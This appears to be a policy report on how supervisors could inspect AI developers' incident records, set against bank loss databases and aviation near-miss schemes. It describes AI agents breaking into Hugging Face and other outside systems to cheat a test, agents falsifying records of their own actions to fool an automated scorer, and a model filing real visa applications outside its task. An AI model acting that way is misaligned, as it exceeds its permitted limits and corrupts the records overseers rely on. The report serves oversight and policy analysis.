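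Anthropic's search took one day to identify its first three incidents, so for almost all of the lag nobody had looked for them. Telling the victim can take longer than searching. OpenAI identified the Medicare breach in August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it emailed a public mailbox.

Lehane conceded that OpenAI should have been much faster. He said the company contacts an affected organisation once it is confident that it has identified an incident, and that some governments want a deep analysis first while others want to hear immediately. A supervisor should therefore ask for both the date of the first flag and the date the developer became confident. If the delay before notice were counted only from the second date, a firm could make it look shorter by taking longer to become confident.

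### The METR and Redwood investigation

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed outside examination of a developer's records in any of these cases. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits in July and August. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI.

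OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour. This scope left out the message boards that agents had used since May and the compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure after 13 July. The investigators were not authorised to judge OpenAI's safeguards or its handling of the incident, so they could not address the missed warnings that would most interest a supervisor.

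OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning and a copy of the main message board, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files. The first set had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, so it couldn't show how many agents used the board without joining the attack. After METR pointed out the limitations in its draft, OpenAI supplied a second set of 1,196, which overlapped with the first and covered the agents that had interacted with the board. The investigators also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.

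METR traced messages to the agents that had written and read them, and established that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. The transcripts did not record when individual actions happened, so the investigators reconstructed the times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but an automated search found only three to six that had considered alerting a human, and none had done so.

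METR also tested how complete the records were. It drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the corresponding actions in the transcripts. It estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board in the period. Inspectors could use the same check at any developer that keeps two independent records of the same events.

The investigators could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI had restricted, or search OpenAI's systems themselves. Most transcripts were missing small pieces, and agents had exchanged some messages outside the main board. By the time OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, agents had enough control over the server that they might have been able to delete entries. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had materially altered the copy but couldn't rule it out.

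In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions. The examples METR found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' written reasoning suggests that the falsification was aimed at the evaluation's automated scorer rather than at people. This may still be the most troubling finding for a supervisor, because machine-made records are useful largely because they survive when staff write nothing, and they are weaker evidence if agents can change them.

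METR had too much material to read by hand, so it left much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The agents produced well over a thousand pages. One missed a large amount of data while making a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR noticed no deliberate deception but was not confident it would have noticed any. An inspector with the same records would also have to choose between reading a small sample and trusting an AI's summary.

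### Where OpenAI's account differs

OpenAI's technical report covers a longer period than METR's, from the first signs in spring to the shutdown of the models in July. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. The two reports agree on the basic course of the attack and on how little the agents did to hide from people. They disagree on why the agents attacked Hugging Face and on whether the falsified records mattered.

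OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal the solutions to the test. METR found that the agents had worked out how to generate the required answers within hours of setting up the board. Most were trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could make those answers look legitimate. When METR had an AI classify 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, about 60 were mainly seeking information about the scorer and about 30 were seeking solutions or other agents' transcripts. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully and thought the two motives were often hard to separate. The difference matters because better protection for the answers would help against theft but do little about agents trying to deceive whoever grades their work.

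OpenAI says that none of the attempts to falsify records that it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. METR found altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI had given it, which METR took to be the authoritative ones. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors read a different log from the transcripts METR received. A supervisor could check by asking to see how the same falsified action appears in each.

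OpenAI also had some control over what METR published. It could redact non-public information, and it allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, whereas METR's private report contained more than 100. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) points out that OpenAI's own report omits the exact prompt it gave the agents.

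Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, told Nolan that OpenAI's terms had made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. David Krueger of the University of Montreal said that groups like METR depend on the developer's goodwill for their access. METR's report partly supports his point. Its investigators wrote that their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction were influenced by knowing that their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They stood by their conclusions and praised OpenAI for sharing so much. But if concern about future access can influence even outside investigators, a supervisor has reason to want access that doesn't depend on the developer's consent.

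## What reporting rules require AI developers to disclose

Wei and Heim found that in July 2025 only China and the EU had legal reporting duties for general-purpose AI. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 take effect at the beginning of 2027. The American and European rules all require a developer to notify the authorities when an event crosses a threshold, but they give the authorities much less power to see the records behind the notice.

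### The American definition

The three states require developers to report "critical safety incidents" and define the term the same way. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A developer that loses control of a model therefore has nothing to report under these three categories unless the model causes such harm.

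The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, whether or not harm results. The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Arnold and Llerena applied this category to the Hugging Face breach in July 2026. The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions to cheat on its test, which may count as deception, but they may just have used every means available. METR's later finding that some agents falsified records of their own actions strengthens the case for deception, although they seem to have been trying to fool an automated scorer. The exclusion for evaluations arguably doesn't apply, because the evaluation was designed to elicit hacking in a closed environment, not an attack on a real company. Catastrophic risk is the hardest condition to meet.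 Better hacking ability raises the risk somewhat, but so do most improvements in AI models, and this attack did limited damage.

California officials said the breach did not meet their reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. At the end of November, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) concluded that no AI breakout had yet clearly met the states' definition.

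Under this definition, the state laws also make the duty to report depend on information that a developer often lacks until it has investigated, such as whether a model was deceiving it or what the episode implies about catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena object that a report should help to produce this information.

### Deadlines, recipients and confidentiality

| Law | Usual deadline | Recipient | Near misses | Training and internal use |
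|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services | Only if they meet the deception category | Covered if the event meets the definition |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | As in California | As in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours | State agency | As in California | As in California |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with code of practice | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Only as supporting data in a report on a serious incident | Disputed for unreleased models |

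If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, California and New York shorten the deadline to 24 hours, and the developer must tell an appropriate authority such as the police. New York's duty also applies as soon as a developer reasonably believes that an incident has occurred, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. This should make it harder for a firm to delay reporting until it has finished investigating. It does not widen the definition of an incident, so a firm that knew every detail of the Hugging Face breach could still conclude that it had nothing to report.

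A report under these laws can be very short. New York requires the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. California's list is similar, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Neither list includes the date of discovery, so an official couldn't work out how long the incident went undetected. The reporting deadlines don't limit that delay, because they start only at discovery. Anthropic's January break-in was discovered in August, so California's 15-day deadline would have started then, even if the law had covered the incident.

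California exempts incident reports from its public records law but allows officials to share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. By the start of 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must also begin publishing annual anonymised reports on critical safety incidents, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. New York also lets its regulator share reports, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Arnold and Llerena criticise some state laws for restricting the sharing of what developers submit about internal use, and they mention Illinois as a state where such information might not be passed on.

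Under SB 53, large developers must assess whether their internal use of their own models could cause a catastrophe and send California a summary every three months, according to the Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. These summaries are confidential and separate from incident reports. They could mention a near miss, but they cover risks the company foresees, so an inspector would still need the company's internal incident log to check whether those risks match what has gone wrong.

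### Whether EU law covered the Hugging Face breach

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to the most powerful general-purpose models, those that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Their developers must "keep track of, document and report" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes it. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

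- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) observes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, is more specific. It gives developers two days to report disruption of critical infrastructure, five for cybersecurity breaches and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Developers can report without admitting wrongdoing.

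Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them of their incidents before the public heard, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack the day after discovering it, so it must have told the Commission within about a day, well inside the code's five-day limit. Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI was required to report the incident.

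Part of the dispute is whether the attack did enough harm to meet the Act's definition of a serious incident. It killed nobody, disrupted no critical infrastructure, and did property damage that was hardly "serious" in the ordinary sense. Fischer and Presta explain that, on this reading, the definition arguably doesn't cover the breach. The Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but it isn't binding. OpenAI may therefore have promised to report more under the code than the Act required.

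Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains that the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible for the attack was an internal research model it had never released. The case for exemption would be weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, if it was already on the market.

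A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepted that the rules don't apply during testing. But the official argued that they apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as had happened with Hugging Face. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) also argues that the breach was reportable, but warns that future incidents may not be.

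The official's reading is sensible for a company whose systems an agent has broken into. But it excludes near misses, because an agent that almost escapes its test environment hasn't affected any market. The supervisor would learn that containment had failed only after the damage had spread outside the developer.

OpenAI's report on the German wiki doesn't fit any of the code's deadlines cleanly. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has said which obligation the company was meeting, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Based on the public facts, OpenAI probably had no clear legal duty to report the incident.

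### A duty to notify and a power to demand records

Under a duty to notify, the developer decides whether an event qualifies and writes the account of it. A power to demand records lets the supervisor ask about things the developer didn't report. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce both the duty and demands for records against the makers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face.

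OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which relies on a Euronews report. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes this as an investigation of both companies. The publicly known steps so far are requests for information, and by mid-October the Commission had not announced a penalty or a finding that either company broke the law. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, has said that its first requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models, but she didn't name the recipients. A company could answer many questions on those subjects by describing its procedures, without handing over its incident log.

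The AI Office can go further. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three powers that escalate:

1. Under Article 91, the office can demand documents and other information it needs to check a developer's compliance.
2. If that isn't enough, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92.
3. It can then require corrective measures and, in serious cases, have a model restricted or withdrawn, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes.

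Fines, including those for incomplete information, can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission also reserves the right to interview company staff and has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, according to Fortune (2026).

Since Article 55 obliges developers to document serious incidents, the AI Office should be able to demand those files. A complete log of near misses would be harder to get, because the office would have to argue that it needed the log to check compliance. None of the three powers lets an inspector open the log on the company's premises and choose what to read. The developer searches its own records and sends the answer, so the office may need a whistleblower, a victim or a second set of records to discover that something is missing. Wilson Sonsini says the office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues",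 which rely even more on cooperation.

No US body appears to have a standing power to inspect an AI developer's internal logs. California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports and summaries. New York's new office can write rules, so it may be able to require fuller reports. The state's attorney general can enforce the law, and an enforcement case could reveal internal records, but someone would have to suspect a violation first. Arnold and Llerena want agencies to have investigative powers because officials often won't know which details they need until a serious incident has happened.

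### The voluntary federal channel

The October guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA covers many of the events the state definition leaves out. After making any reports the law requires, developers can voluntarily share control incidents and near misses with CAISSI at NIST and with the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. According to National Law Review, the agencies want these reports to focus on what the agent did without permission, why it did so, and any system it compromised.

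*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in October. A model was supposed to complete a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems. The state laws would hardly cover this case, since there was no injury and no obvious deception that raised catastrophic risk. But as Hoefer points out, it looks much like a control incident, because the agent acted outside the limits of its task. Anthropic itself reported the incident to the government.

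The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force created that month, then said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. In mid-October it put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for developers to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. At the end of November, however, Fischer and Presta still found no federal law that clearly required companies to report breakouts. A developer may leave out the cases that embarrass it most, so a supervisor can't treat the reports submitted through this process as complete.

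The voluntary guidance may still influence what firms record. According to National Law Review, courts and others will likely use it as a benchmark for whether a developer acted reasonably. This gives firms a reason to keep the recommended logs, but Hoefer notes that a candid report could help a plaintiff or prosecutor prove what a company knew and when.

### Where to set the threshold

A high threshold keeps the number of reports manageable. If a near-miss rule covered even a small fraction of the 9.2 million transcripts that Anthropic's wider search picked out, a state office with a few staff could easily miss an important one. Writing reports also takes time from people who may still be containing the incident, and a broad rule could discourage firms from searching their old transcripts.

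Each additional reporting regime adds work for developers. Suppose a developer discovers on 1 March 2027 that one of its models has broken into a company's systems and caused enough harm to meet every regime's definition of a reportable incident. It would have to report to New York and Illinois by 4 March, to the EU by 6 March under the five-day rule, and to California by 16 March. It might also report to CISA, CAISSI, the NSA and the White House task force. Much of the content would be the same, so a common form would reduce the work without changing the thresholds.

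One argument for lower reporting thresholds is that the current ones have revealed little. GovAI notes that the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, companies that agents had attacked, and the developers' own announcements, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting rules. Fischer and Presta add that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's tests, and that Google told the public nearly two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. The government would learn of an incident that killed 50 people or did a billion dollars of damage even without a reporting rule.

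GovAI recommends that mandatory reporting include near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, and that rules specify which data developers must preserve. Arnold and Llerena would require a report when an event could change the government's understanding of the risks, for instance because it was unexpected or exposed a security failure. That is closer to what a supervisor needs, but the developer would again have to judge what counts as unexpected. Even *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues that broadly supports California's approach, says the state needs to ensure that it gets enough information on serious incidents.

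Some objections to a lower reporting threshold are to long, urgent reports, and a lower threshold doesn't have to mean more of those. Arnold and Llerena suggest that developers send a brief notice first and a full account once they have contained the problem, and that less serious events go into periodic reports. They would also let companies combine and anonymise some reports. This would cut costs, but supervisors can't use anonymous reports to judge a particular firm.

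A simple trigger would be any case in which an agent enters an outside organisation's systems without permission. The developer wouldn't have to decide whether the model had been deceptive or whether catastrophic risk had increased. The rule would have covered the break-ins at Hugging Face and the Medicare portal, the four that Anthropic found and the three involving Gemini. A small office could read reports on that many cases. The rule wouldn't cover most near misses, and probably not the wiki incident, where the agents seem to have posted on pages that anyone could edit. For those, a supervisor would need periodic reports or access to the log.

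## Banks' operational-loss databases

Since the early 2000s, large banks have kept databases of their losses from fraud, error and system failure. Banking supervisors already receive periodic reports and can also read the databases themselves. Under one version of the international standard, a bank that records more losses must hold more capital, which can discourage honest record-keeping.

### How a bank records a loss

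The international rules come from the Basel Committee's *Calculation of RWA for operational risk* (RWA stands for risk-weighted assets, which regulators use to calculate how much capital a bank needs). Operational risk is the risk of losing money through failures of processes, people or systems, or through outside events. It includes fines and lawsuits but not bad strategy or damage to the bank's reputation. The unauthorised trades that bankrupted Barings Bank in 1995 were an operational risk, whereas a borrower who can't repay is normally a credit risk.

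The committee sorts losses into seven types. The last column of the table gives the average time large banks took to discover each type, according to *Operational and cyber risks in the financial sector* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2020).

| Event type | Example | Average days to discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Internal fraud | A trader hides unauthorised trades | 299 |
| External fraud | A thief takes over customers' accounts | 117 |
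| Employment practices and workplace safety | An employee wins a discrimination claim | 165 |
| Clients, products and business practices | Sales staff push unsuitable products | 566 |
| Damage to physical assets | A flood ruins a branch | 60 |
| Business disruption and system failures | A software fault stops payments | 77 |
| Execution, delivery and process management | A clerk enters the wrong amount | 254 |

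Suppose a clerk sends a €500,000 payment twice on 3 March, a colleague notices on 20 May, and the bank enters the loss in its accounts on 30 June. The bank must record the date of occurrence, if it can establish one, and the dates of discovery and accounting. It must also record any recoveries and describe the cause, in more detail for larger losses. If the recipient returns €440,000 in October, the net loss is €60,000. The bank can't deduct the returned money until it arrives, and supervisors can ask for proof of receipt.

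An event counts towards the bank's average losses if its net cost over ten years is at least €20,000, although national supervisors can raise this minimum to €100,000 for larger banks. Losses with a common root cause form a single event, so a bank can't keep a large loss out of the data by splitting it into small ones. The average normally covers ten years of losses.

If the recipient of the duplicate payment had returned €490,000, the net loss would have been €10,000 and the event would have dropped out of the calculation, even though the clerk's mistake and the missing check would have been the same. The calculation also omits near misses, because the standard doesn't require banks to record an event that cost nothing. Its examples of internal fraud include unauthorised types of transaction only "with monetary loss", so a rogue trade that makes a profit doesn't qualify. Banks may log such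 events for their own risk managers, but the entries don't affect this calculation.

### What examiners can read

Bank examiners have much wider access than the state officials who receive AI incident reports. US law lets examiners of national banks look into all of a bank's affairs and question its staff under oath, so they don't have to wait for the bank to decide that an event is reportable. Under the Basel standard, supervisors can also request a bank's past loss data, sorted into the seven types, and are supposed to review the quality of the data periodically.

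Large US banks also routinely send their loss data to the Federal Reserve. *The information value of past losses in operational risk* describes a reporting form that covered institutions with at least $50 billion in assets when Curti and Migueis collected their data. Each bank reported the amount, dates, type and description of individual losses, going back to when it began collecting them systematically. The Federal Reserve therefore has each named bank's individual entries, and examiners can check them against the bank's own records.

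US regulators treat the information they collect in a bank examination, and their conclusions, as confidential. A bank generally can't publish examiners' findings without permission, and the Freedom of Information Act exempts examination reports and related records from disclosure. A bank can also give examiners legally privileged documents without losing the privilege against others.

Under the Federal Reserve's rules, a copy of a bank's business record is confidential when the regulator holds it, but the bank's own copy doesn't become confidential supervisory information just because an examiner has read it. Someone suing the bank can still try to obtain that copy from the bank, and this gap in protection would matter to an AI developer.

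These rules also do not restrict how the regulator uses the records. If examiners find a violation, the agency can order changes or impose a fine. Bank supervisors therefore have access to the records at every level, including for enforcement, while the records are kept secret from the public.

Loss databases are weak evidence that inspectors can read everything without making staff less candid in what they record. If a bank sends a €500,000 payment twice by mistake, the loss appears in the accounts whether or not the clerk is candid. Candour matters more in explaining why the payment went out twice, and the standard requires little detail about that for a small loss.

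### How a recorded loss can raise capital requirements

Capital is mainly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors suffer. Banks usually find it more expensive than borrowing, so they have a reason to keep the requirement low. The Basel standard calculates it in steps:

1. It measures the scale of a bank's business from items such as interest, fees and trading results. This is the business indicator.
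2. It multiplies the first €1 billion of the indicator by 12%, the part between €1 billion and €30 billion by 15%, and anything above that by 18%. The sum is the business indicator component (BIC). A bank with an indicator of about €6.87 billion has a BIC of €1 billion.
3. It multiplies the bank's average annual operational losses over ten years by 15 to get the loss component (LC).
4. It combines the two:

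capital = BIC × ln(e − 1 + (LC / BIC)^0.8)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and e is about 2.718. Everything after the BIC is the internal loss multiplier. When LC equals BIC, the expression in brackets equals e, so the multiplier is 1 and the bank's loss history neither raises nor lowers its capital. The table applies the formula to a bank with a BIC of €1,000 million.

| Average annual losses (€ million) | LC (€ million) | Multiplier | Capital (€ million) |
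|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.541 | 541 |
| 33.3 | 500 | 0.830 | 830 |
| 66.7 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 133.3 | 2,000 | 1.241 | 1,241 |

Doubling the losses from €66.7 million raises required capital by only 24%, because the exponent and the logarithm both dampen the effect. But recording a loss still costs the bank money. If this bank records another €10 million loss, its ten-year average rises by €1 million, its LC by €15 million and its required capital by about €4.4 million. The increase lasts until the loss leaves the ten-year window. Until then, the bank has to fund €4.4 million with expensive capital, though it doesn't lose that amount.

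A bank could try to lower its capital requirement by describing an operational loss as a credit loss or an ordinary expense. To guard against this, the standard requires banks to have their data independently reviewed. A bank can exclude an old loss only with its supervisor's approval and after keeping it in the database for a minimum period (three years, for example), and it must publish the number and total amount of exclusions. A bank with poor data can't use a multiplier below 1, and its supervisor may impose one above 1. Otherwise, a bank with heavy losses could hold less capital by keeping bad records.

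### Why some regulators drop the multiplier

The Basel standard allows national supervisors to set the multiplier to 1 for every bank. Capital then depends only on the scale of the business, so recording another loss doesn't change the requirement. Banks with an indicator above €1 billion must still publish their annual losses for the past ten years, so supervisors and investors keep access to the information.

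The EU set the multiplier to 1 in rules that took effect in January 2025. The reasons given in the legislation are simplicity and equal treatment of banks across member states, not a fear that banks would hide losses. According to ORX's *How will CRR3 reshape Pillar 1 capital in the EU?*, the UK has also set the multiplier to 1, in rules that it delayed until 2027 partly because of uncertainty about American plans. The UK regulator can require more capital from an individual bank after reviewing its risks, so it has less need for a general formula based on past losses. ORX's *Basel III SMA implementation tracker* shows that Canada, by contrast, counts loss history for its larger banks.

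The US is moving towards the European position. Its existing standardised requirements include no charge for operational risk, although the largest international banks must also calculate requirements using their own models. In 2023, regulators proposed using the loss multiplier with a minimum of 1. In March 2026, they replaced that proposal with one that bases the charge on a bank's volume of business (OCC, 2026). The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) gives a formula without a loss multiplier.

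The Federal Reserve's board voted 6–1 to seek comment on the 2026 proposals, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (2026). In early December it was still preparing to finalize them, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026).

Even if the proposal becomes final, recorded losses could influence US capital requirements. Curti and Migueis point out that the Federal Reserve has used past operational losses in its stress tests to estimate what banks would lose in a severe recession, and the results help set capital requirements. A regulator that wants to stop penalizing banks for recording losses therefore has to check every place where it uses the loss data.

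### Whether past losses predict future ones

The argument for the multiplier is that a bank's past losses help predict its future risk. Curti and Migueis tested this on 300,549 losses of at least $20,000 at 38 large US bank holding companies from 2000 to 2017. The losses totaled over $230 billion, and 78% of that came from clients, products and business practices, the category that includes mis-selling. Event counts would have been a misleading guide to how the losses were distributed across categories.

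The researchers used each bank's losses over four quarters to predict its total losses in the next quarter, controlling for size, profitability, capital and several other factors. A 1% increase in average losses was associated with a 0.51% increase in the next quarter's losses. When they separated the number of losses from their average size, a 1% increase in number was associated with a 0.85% increase in future losses, compared with 0.39% for size. Adding both measures raised the share of variation the model explained from 68% to 78%.

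The number of past losses at a bank helped predict its future losses in all seven categories. The connection was weakest for damage to physical assets, as expected if past losses reflect the quality of a bank's controls, because closer oversight of clerks doesn't prevent floods. Losses at other banks also helped predict a bank's losses, even after accounting for the bank's own history. A supervisor with data from the whole industry can therefore learn something about one bank's risk that isn't in that bank's own log.

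Some banks may record losses more thoroughly than others, in which case a bank with many recorded losses one year would tend to have many the next, even if it were no riskier than other banks. Curti and Migueis partly addressed this by comparing each bank with its own usual level. The effect of total losses fell from 0.51% to 0.18%, but the effect of the number of losses was still 0.78%. Permanent differences between banks can't explain that result, though a bank that gradually improved its recording could still distort it.

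The main analysis dated losses by when they happened. Banks discover many losses months later, so a supervisor at the time would have seen only some of the losses. The researchers repeated the analysis using accounting dates, and the results were similar.

They also compared loss history with the number of problems that Federal Reserve examiners had found in each bank's handling of operational risk. Adding the number of problems to a model without past losses raised the share of variation it explained from 70.1% to 70.5%, while adding the number and size of past losses instead raised it to 79.6%. A count of problems is a crude summary of what examiners know, so the comparison doesn't capture the full value of their visits. It does suggest that a supervisor with access to a firm's log would be unwise to rely only on its own list of problems.

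*The Determinants of Operational Risk in U.S. Financial Institutions* (Chernobai, Jorion and Yu, 2011) examined the causes of publicly reported losses at US financial firms from 1980 to 2005. According to Curti and Migueis, the sample contained 2,426 events from a commercial database. Most of the events could be traced to a breakdown of internal control. The firms that suffered them tended to be younger and more complex, with higher credit risk and chief executives who received more of their pay in options and bonuses.

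This supports the view that losses reveal something about how a firm is run. But public reports tend to cover large or scandalous losses. The 2,426 events are less than 1% of the number that Curti and Migueis later obtained from confidential bank reports for a shorter period. The finding about internal control is also less surprising because the usual definition of operational risk already includes failed processes.

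Neither study tested whether a capital charge leads banks to record fewer losses. Curti and Migueis argue that using past losses would make capital requirements follow risk more closely. They may well be right about the data they had, but tying capital more closely to recorded losses would also give banks more reason to change what they record. A supervisor can avoid most of this conflict by studying the losses without using them in an automatic formula.

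### How ORX pools losses without naming banks

A single bank has too few very large losses to learn much from its own history. In 2002, a group of banks founded ORX, an association for sharing loss data anonymously. Members voluntarily submit losses of at least €20,000, using common definitions based on the Basel types. Each entry has a reference number, region, business line, event type, amount, dates and the bank's size category (small, medium or large). Aldasoro and colleagues, who had access to the database for research, could not link an event to any particular bank.

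A study of more than 700,000 losses at 74 large banks between 2002 and 2017 found that it took an average of 251 days to discover an event and another 184 days for the loss to appear in the accounts. For improper business practices, the two periods together averaged 827 days, partly because lawsuits take so long. Banks in North America discovered losses after an average of 146 days, compared with 403 in western Europe. Differences in supervision and in the mix of events may each explain some of this gap.

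Because of these lags, losses as a share of income peaked in 2009 when the researchers grouped them by date of discovery, but in 2011 when they used the accounting date. They also dropped entries after 2017, because banks had not yet discovered many of the most recent losses. A supervisor of AI developers would need to be equally wary of an apparent fall in incidents over the last few months. ORX's *Understanding how operational risk losses mature* (2026) finds that large losses can keep growing for years after a bank first reports them, so the first figure for a loss may be too low.

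ORX shows that competitors will pool sensitive records if nobody can tell whose they are, but a supervisor judging a particular bank still needs reports that name it, like those the Federal Reserve collects. AI developers would find such a pool harder to set up, because a handful of frontier developers are harder to keep anonymous than 74 banks. For example, an entry about hundreds of agents attacking a company that hosts AI models would identify OpenAI even if it left out the name.

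### What an AI supervisor could borrow

Common categories would be the easiest part to adopt, though the Basel types would not suit AI incidents. An agent that exceeds its instructions might count as a "model / system misoperation", alongside data-entry errors and missed deadlines. That label would tell a supervisor little. A useful list for AI would have separate categories for incidents such as unauthorised access to outside systems, evasion of monitoring, falsified records and mistakes in training procedures. The rule about common causes would transfer well. The attack on Hugging Face, which about 700 agents joined, would count as one event, however many transcripts they produced.

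AI developers could record the dates of occurrence and discovery just as banks do. The American state reporting forms do not collect these dates in full. The accounting date has no direct equivalent, but a developer could instead record when it confirmed an incident and when it finished the repair.

Reconciliation with the accounts would take more work. A bank keeps accounts for many reasons besides risk management, and auditors check them. An examiner can pick a large settlement or write-off from the accounts and ask to see the matching entry in the loss database. An inspector at an AI developer would start from other records that staff create as they work, such as revoked credentials, servers taken offline, paused training runs and emails to affected companies. OpenAI's emergency repair of its package server in July 2026 left several such records, and each should lead to an entry in the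 incident log. This method could reveal an event that staff had dealt with but left out of the log, though not one that nobody had noticed.

Measuring losses in money lets a bank set a clear minimum, add losses from fraud to losses from typing errors, and compare one year with another, but many AI events cause no monetary loss. In the loss studies, the number of losses predicted future trouble better than their average size did, so a supervisor could partly avoid this problem by counting AI events without assigning each one a monetary value. It would still need a minimum as clear as the banks' €20,000, and the word "significant" in the federal definition of a control incident is too vague to provide one.

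## Aviation reporting schemes that limit what the regulator sees

Unlike a duplicate bank payment, a pilot's misreading of an instruction may leave no trace if the aircraft lands safely. Regulators have therefore had to offer pilots something in return for reports. Under the largest US scheme, the regulator doesn't normally learn who wrote a report.

### How pilots came to report to NASA

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance while approaching Dulles Airport in cloud, descended too early and hit a mountaintop in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), a United crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

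NASA adds in an older newsletter that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, had also received notice of the United flight. If so, the regulator knew about the near miss that mattered most but had no reliable way to pass on the warning.

The FAA started its own reporting programme in spring 1975 and promised confidentiality and no punishment. Most aviation organisations opposed it. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, explains that contributors to an earlier FAA study of near collisions believed the agency had manipulated or left out their data. The FAA had also run a near-miss scheme from 1968 to 1971 and withdrew its promise of immunity after about a year. Reports then fell so far that the agency abandoned the scheme.

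The FAA therefore asked NASA, the US space agency, to collect the reports. NASA's researchers were already studying human error in flight, and they had no power to punish anyone. Organisations of pilots and air traffic controllers agreed to recommend the scheme to their members after the FAA agreed to keep the names of airlines and aircraft models out of the database. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened on 15 April 1976, and reports rose about tenfold.

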